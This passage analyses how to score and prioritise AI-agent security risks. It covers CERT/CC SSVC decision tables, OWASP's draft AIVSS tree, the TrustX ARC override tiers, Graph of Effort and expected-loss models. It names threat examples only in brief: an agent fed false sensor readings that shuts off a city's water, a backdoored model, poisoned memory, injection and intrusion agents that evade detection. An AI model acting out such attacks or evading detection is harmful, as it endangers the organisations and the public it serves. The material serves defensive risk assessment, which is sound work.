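Koscinski and colleagues describe a smaller table, with nine cells, that gives the answer to the last question. One side of the table shows how much the mission depends on the system, and the other shows how badly the public could suffer. Irreversible harm gives "high" even if the system hardly matters to the mission. Nesting the tables meant that the designers had to fill in 36 + 9 = 45 cells instead of 108.

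CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* discourages organisations from changing the questions but encourages them to set the outcomes to suit their appetite for risk. A hospital and a games company can therefore agree on the facts about a flaw and still respond differently. A decision table shows this policy in its outcomes, whereas a weight in a formula can mix policy with a factual claim.

A short list of outcomes also produces many ties. Koscinski and colleagues found that the categories held so many flaws that it was hard to decide which ones to fix first. A team with 200 flaws marked Attend still needs a way to order them.

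### A draft tree for AI agents

In AIVSS version 0.8, OWASP announced work with industry and academic partners on an SSVC approach to agent risks. Its decision trees are meant to turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix, and OWASP invites contributions to a draft. *AI Security*, an article by the security company Spektion, mentions an OWASP calculator that covers both AIVSS and SSVC. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* page has a complete draft table, but the page's introduction is still a placeholder and no finished version of the tree seems to have appeared.

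The draft has 27 rows, based on three questions with three answers each:

- **Exploitation** has the same three answers as in CISA's tree.
- **Agentic impact level** is "copilot" for a heavily constrained assistant, "specialist" for an agent with autonomy in one domain, or "prime mover" for one with broad autonomy that can direct other systems.
- **Systemic impact** is "contained", "significant" or "critical", depending on what the agent can affect.

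The outcomes are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle and Immediate. In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false readings to an agent at a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water supply. If nobody has published or used such an attack, the path is "no exploitation, prime mover, critical" and the outcome is Immediate. If the agent were only a copilot, the outcome would be Out-of-Cycle.

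Although a table can express any interaction, this one contains none that a sum couldn't reproduce. The following points give the right outcome for all 27 rows:

| Question | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Agentic impact level | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Systemic impact | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A total of 0 means Defer, 2 to 5 means Scheduled, 6 to 10 means Out-of-Cycle, and 11 or more means Immediate. The table is still easier to defend, because nobody has to explain why active exploitation is worth seven points, and a reviewer who disagrees can point to a specific row.

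Nesting tables keeps the draft small. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* combines three other ratings in a second table of 27 rows, and each of those ratings has its own supporting table. The table for execution power, for example, includes the agent's autonomy of action. If designers split ten three-level factors into groups of three, four and three, reduced each group to one three-level rating and then combined those ratings, they would need 27 + 81 + 27 + 27 = 162 rows instead of the 59,049 needed in a single table.

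However, the intermediate ratings can lose important information. In the draft, an agent is a prime mover whenever at least two of the three ratings are at their highest level. An agent with "constrained" execution power is therefore a prime mover if it adapts continuously to its surroundings and nobody can trace its behaviour. By definition, this agent has little ability to act on its own, yet a prime mover is supposed to have broad autonomy. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in it and the possible damage was contained, the misclassification would raise the outcome from Out-of-Cycle to Immediate.

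The draft also doesn't use the AIVSS score or the severity band, so a team that followed OWASP's advice to use both methods would get two separate answers. Most of the draft describes the agent. CERT/CC recommends assessing the agentic impact level for the whole system instead of for each flaw, and systemic impact depends largely on what the agent can reach. Two flaws in the same agent would therefore often get the same outcome, even if one exposed a harmless setting and the other gave an attacker complete control. CISA's tree separates such flaws with its question about control.

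### Sums with an override

A team can keep its sum and add an override for the cases where it is most worried about low ratings offsetting high ones. For example, it could put any threat rated 3 on both autonomy and remediation resistance in the top tier, whatever its total. This override covers 16 of the 256 combinations, with sums as low as 6. None of the four invented threats meets the condition, so their order doesn't change.

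A broader override can change the order a lot. If a single 3 is enough for the top tier, the backdoored model, the poisoned memory entry and the one-off injection all qualify. The intrusion agent doesn't, because it has four 2s, so it ranks below the one-off injection even though its sum is 8 and the injection's is 5.

TrustX ARC uses the broader kind. An assessor averages an agent's ratings on the twelve dimensions, leaving out any that don't apply. The agent is High risk if any rating is 3 or if it operates with full autonomy. Otherwise, it is Medium if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and Low if every rating is 1. Liu and colleagues apply the rule to seven typical agents:

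| Agent | Total | Average | Highest rating | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 23 | 1.92 | 3 | High |
| Decision support system | 17 | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Transaction agent | 15 | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete tool | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

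The decision support system is rated High only because it handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and that an average would hide the regulated data.

The average is supposed to help separate Medium from Low, but it never affects the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one rating of 2, which already makes the agent Medium. The tier depends only on the highest rating and the autonomy level.

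As a result, an agent with twelve 2s is Medium with a total of 24, while the decision support system is High with a total of 17. Only one of the 531,441 possible combinations of ratings is Low, and more than 99% are High. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven examples is Low, not even the autocomplete tool.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the rule too restrictive. They cite voice technology that was valuable in Britain's National Health Service despite its high-risk features, but argue that identifying such features early leads to better safeguards. Rating errors are another problem. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, the chance of at least one false 3 is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Limiting the override to two or three well-tested factors would avoid most of these false alarms.

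### Taking the lowest score

Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, estimate how much effort an attacker would need to exploit a software flaw with AI. They divide an attack into finding victims, preparing the malicious package, delivering it and running it. For each step, an analyst asks up to three questions:

1. Is there an AI tool or model ready to use? If so, the step scores 0.
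2. If not, is there a dataset or training setup for building one? If so, it scores 1.
3. If not, can the attacker generate training data automatically? If so, it scores 2, and otherwise 3.

The result is the lowest step score, and a low result means AI makes the attack easier. Mehra and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because people disagree about words like "medium". If the levels are renumbered in the same order, the same step still scores lowest, because each level means the same thing at every step.

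The first example is a flaw in service-desk software that lets an attacker send commands to a database through the login page. Finding victims scores 2, because the attacker would have to build a model from automatically collected web pages. Preparing and delivering the request both score 0, because a language model can write it. The example leaves out the last step, and the result is 0.

But an attacker has to complete every necessary step. The lowest score shows whether AI makes any part of the attack easy, and the highest shows how hard it would be to use AI for the whole attack. For this flaw, the highest score is 2. Language models can write text and code for so many purposes that most attacks will probably contain at least one step that scores 0, so the lowest score will do little to distinguish them.

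The result can also depend on which steps the analyst skips. The second example is a flaw that lets someone with local access crash a network switch by typing a command. Mehra and colleagues score only the search for victims, which they give a 3, so the result is 3. They say a team using this score alone could ignore the flaw. They skip the typing of the command because ordinary automation software would suit it better than AI. Elsewhere, though, they say that a step that simple rules can automate scores 0. Giving the typing step a 0 would change the result from 3 to 0. They acknowledge that the method's design still needs testing against real attacks.

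### Estimating frequency, success and cost

Tables, overrides and lowest scores all avoid arithmetic that ratings can't support, but none of them estimates how much harm to expect. A probabilistic model does this with quantities that can be multiplied:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that each step succeeds × loss per successful attack

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a company faces 20 attempts a year by intrusion agents like the one in the running example. The agent gets in 10% of the time, then avoids detection long enough 50% of the time, and then reaches the payment system 20% of the time. Each successful attack costs the company $400,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $400,000 = $80,000 a year. If better AI doubled the attempts and raised the chance of getting in to 15%, the expected loss would be $240,000 a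 year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does this on a larger scale. It contains nine models of cyberattacks, each broken into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The models need estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. They also need a link between these quantities and AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.

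Barrett, Murray and colleagues got the estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts. The human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people revise their answers after seeing those of others. The researchers then used a computer to draw many values from the estimated ranges and show how uncertain the final figure was.

These inputs are much harder to supply than a rating from 0 to 3. An expert has to judge what a higher test score would mean for attacks on real companies, and has few observed cases to learn from. Simulated experts may add little independent evidence, since language models rating CVSS metrics tended to make the same mistakes.

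Errors also multiply. If each of the five inputs in the intrusion example could be wrong by a factor of two, the true loss could be anywhere from $2,500 to $2.56 million. The extremes are unlikely, because independent errors partly cancel. Treating a factor of two as one standard deviation for each input gives a typical range of about $17,000 to $377,000. That range may be narrow enough to reject a $1 million defence that would prevent only this attack, but not to decide whether to buy one that costs $100,000 a year.

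A team can estimate the loss for one typical threat in each cell of a small table, instead of for every threat, and use the results to set the outcomes. Assessors then only have to find the right cell, and the team can later use incident records to find which cells are wrong. If threats marked "Routine" turn out to cause larger losses than those marked "This week", the team can change those two outcomes without redesigning a formula.
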